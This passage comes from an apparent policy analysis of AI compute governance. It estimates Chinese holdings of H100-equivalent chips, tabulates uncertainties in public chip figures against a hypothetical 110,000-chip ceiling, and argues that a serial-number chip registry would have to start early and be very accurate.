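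Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to New York Times figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. This total resembles the Epoch figure that leaves out smuggled chips. If the New York Times total also leaves them out, adding Epoch's range for smuggling brings it to between 1.45 million and 2.76 million. The true range is wider, because the 1.16 million is an estimate. The uncertainty will probably grow with production. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs in 2026 and that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips.

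### Today's errors beside a ceiling

The table compares some of these errors and disagreements with the ceiling of 110,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example:

| Source of doubt | H100-equivalents | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range for CoreWeave's stock | 55,000 | Half |
| Epoch and the Commerce Department on Huawei's output in 2025 | At least 375,000 | 3.4 times |
| Correction to Amazon's Trainium2 chips | 730,000 | 6.6 times |
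| Epoch and Nvidia on shipments to October 2025 | 750,000 | 6.8 times |
| Error over Oracle's chips | 1,000,000 | 9 times |
| Width of the range for chips smuggled into China | 1,300,000 | 12 times |

Nobody could verify such a ceiling by subtraction from public figures. Errors of this size would overwhelm any ceiling below around a million H100-equivalents. A ceiling that high would hardly restrict what a military could train. At 40 percent of its rated speed, a closed stock of that size could perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the training limits compared earlier, in about 29 days.

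Governments, however, would not have to rely on public figures. Nvidia could have told Epoch exactly how many Blackwell chips it had shipped, and Amazon did eventually disclose its Trainium2 numbers. Full access to the records of chip designers, server makers and the five largest owners would probably remove most of the uncertainty in the rows about American companies. It would help much less with smuggled chips, whose owners want no record, and with Huawei's output if China withheld the company's records.

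### Old stock and new chips

New chips, which a registry could follow from the factory, would soon provide more of a country's computing capacity than older ones. World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range from 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's research. If a country's capacity grew at that rate after its registry began, chips from before the registry would make up about 30 percent of it after one year and 9 percent after two.

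An inaccurate opening balance would still matter. Under a fixed ceiling, 50,000 H100-equivalents hidden on the first day would be as large a violation in the third year as in the first, even if rivals' computing power had grown tenfold by then.

The registry would also have to become more accurate as the number of chips grows. In its first year, it would have to record 2.3 million new H100-equivalents, and missing more than 0.43 percent of them could use up the 10,000 of slack. By the end of the second year, it would have recorded almost 10 million and could miss only 0.1 percent. An estimate based on revenue and prices could not be that accurate, but a list of serial numbers could, because a gap in it identifies particular chips and the last company that had them.

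The registry's start date therefore matters a great deal. At the current growth rate, every seven months of delay doubles the stock that somebody will have to reconstruct from invoices.
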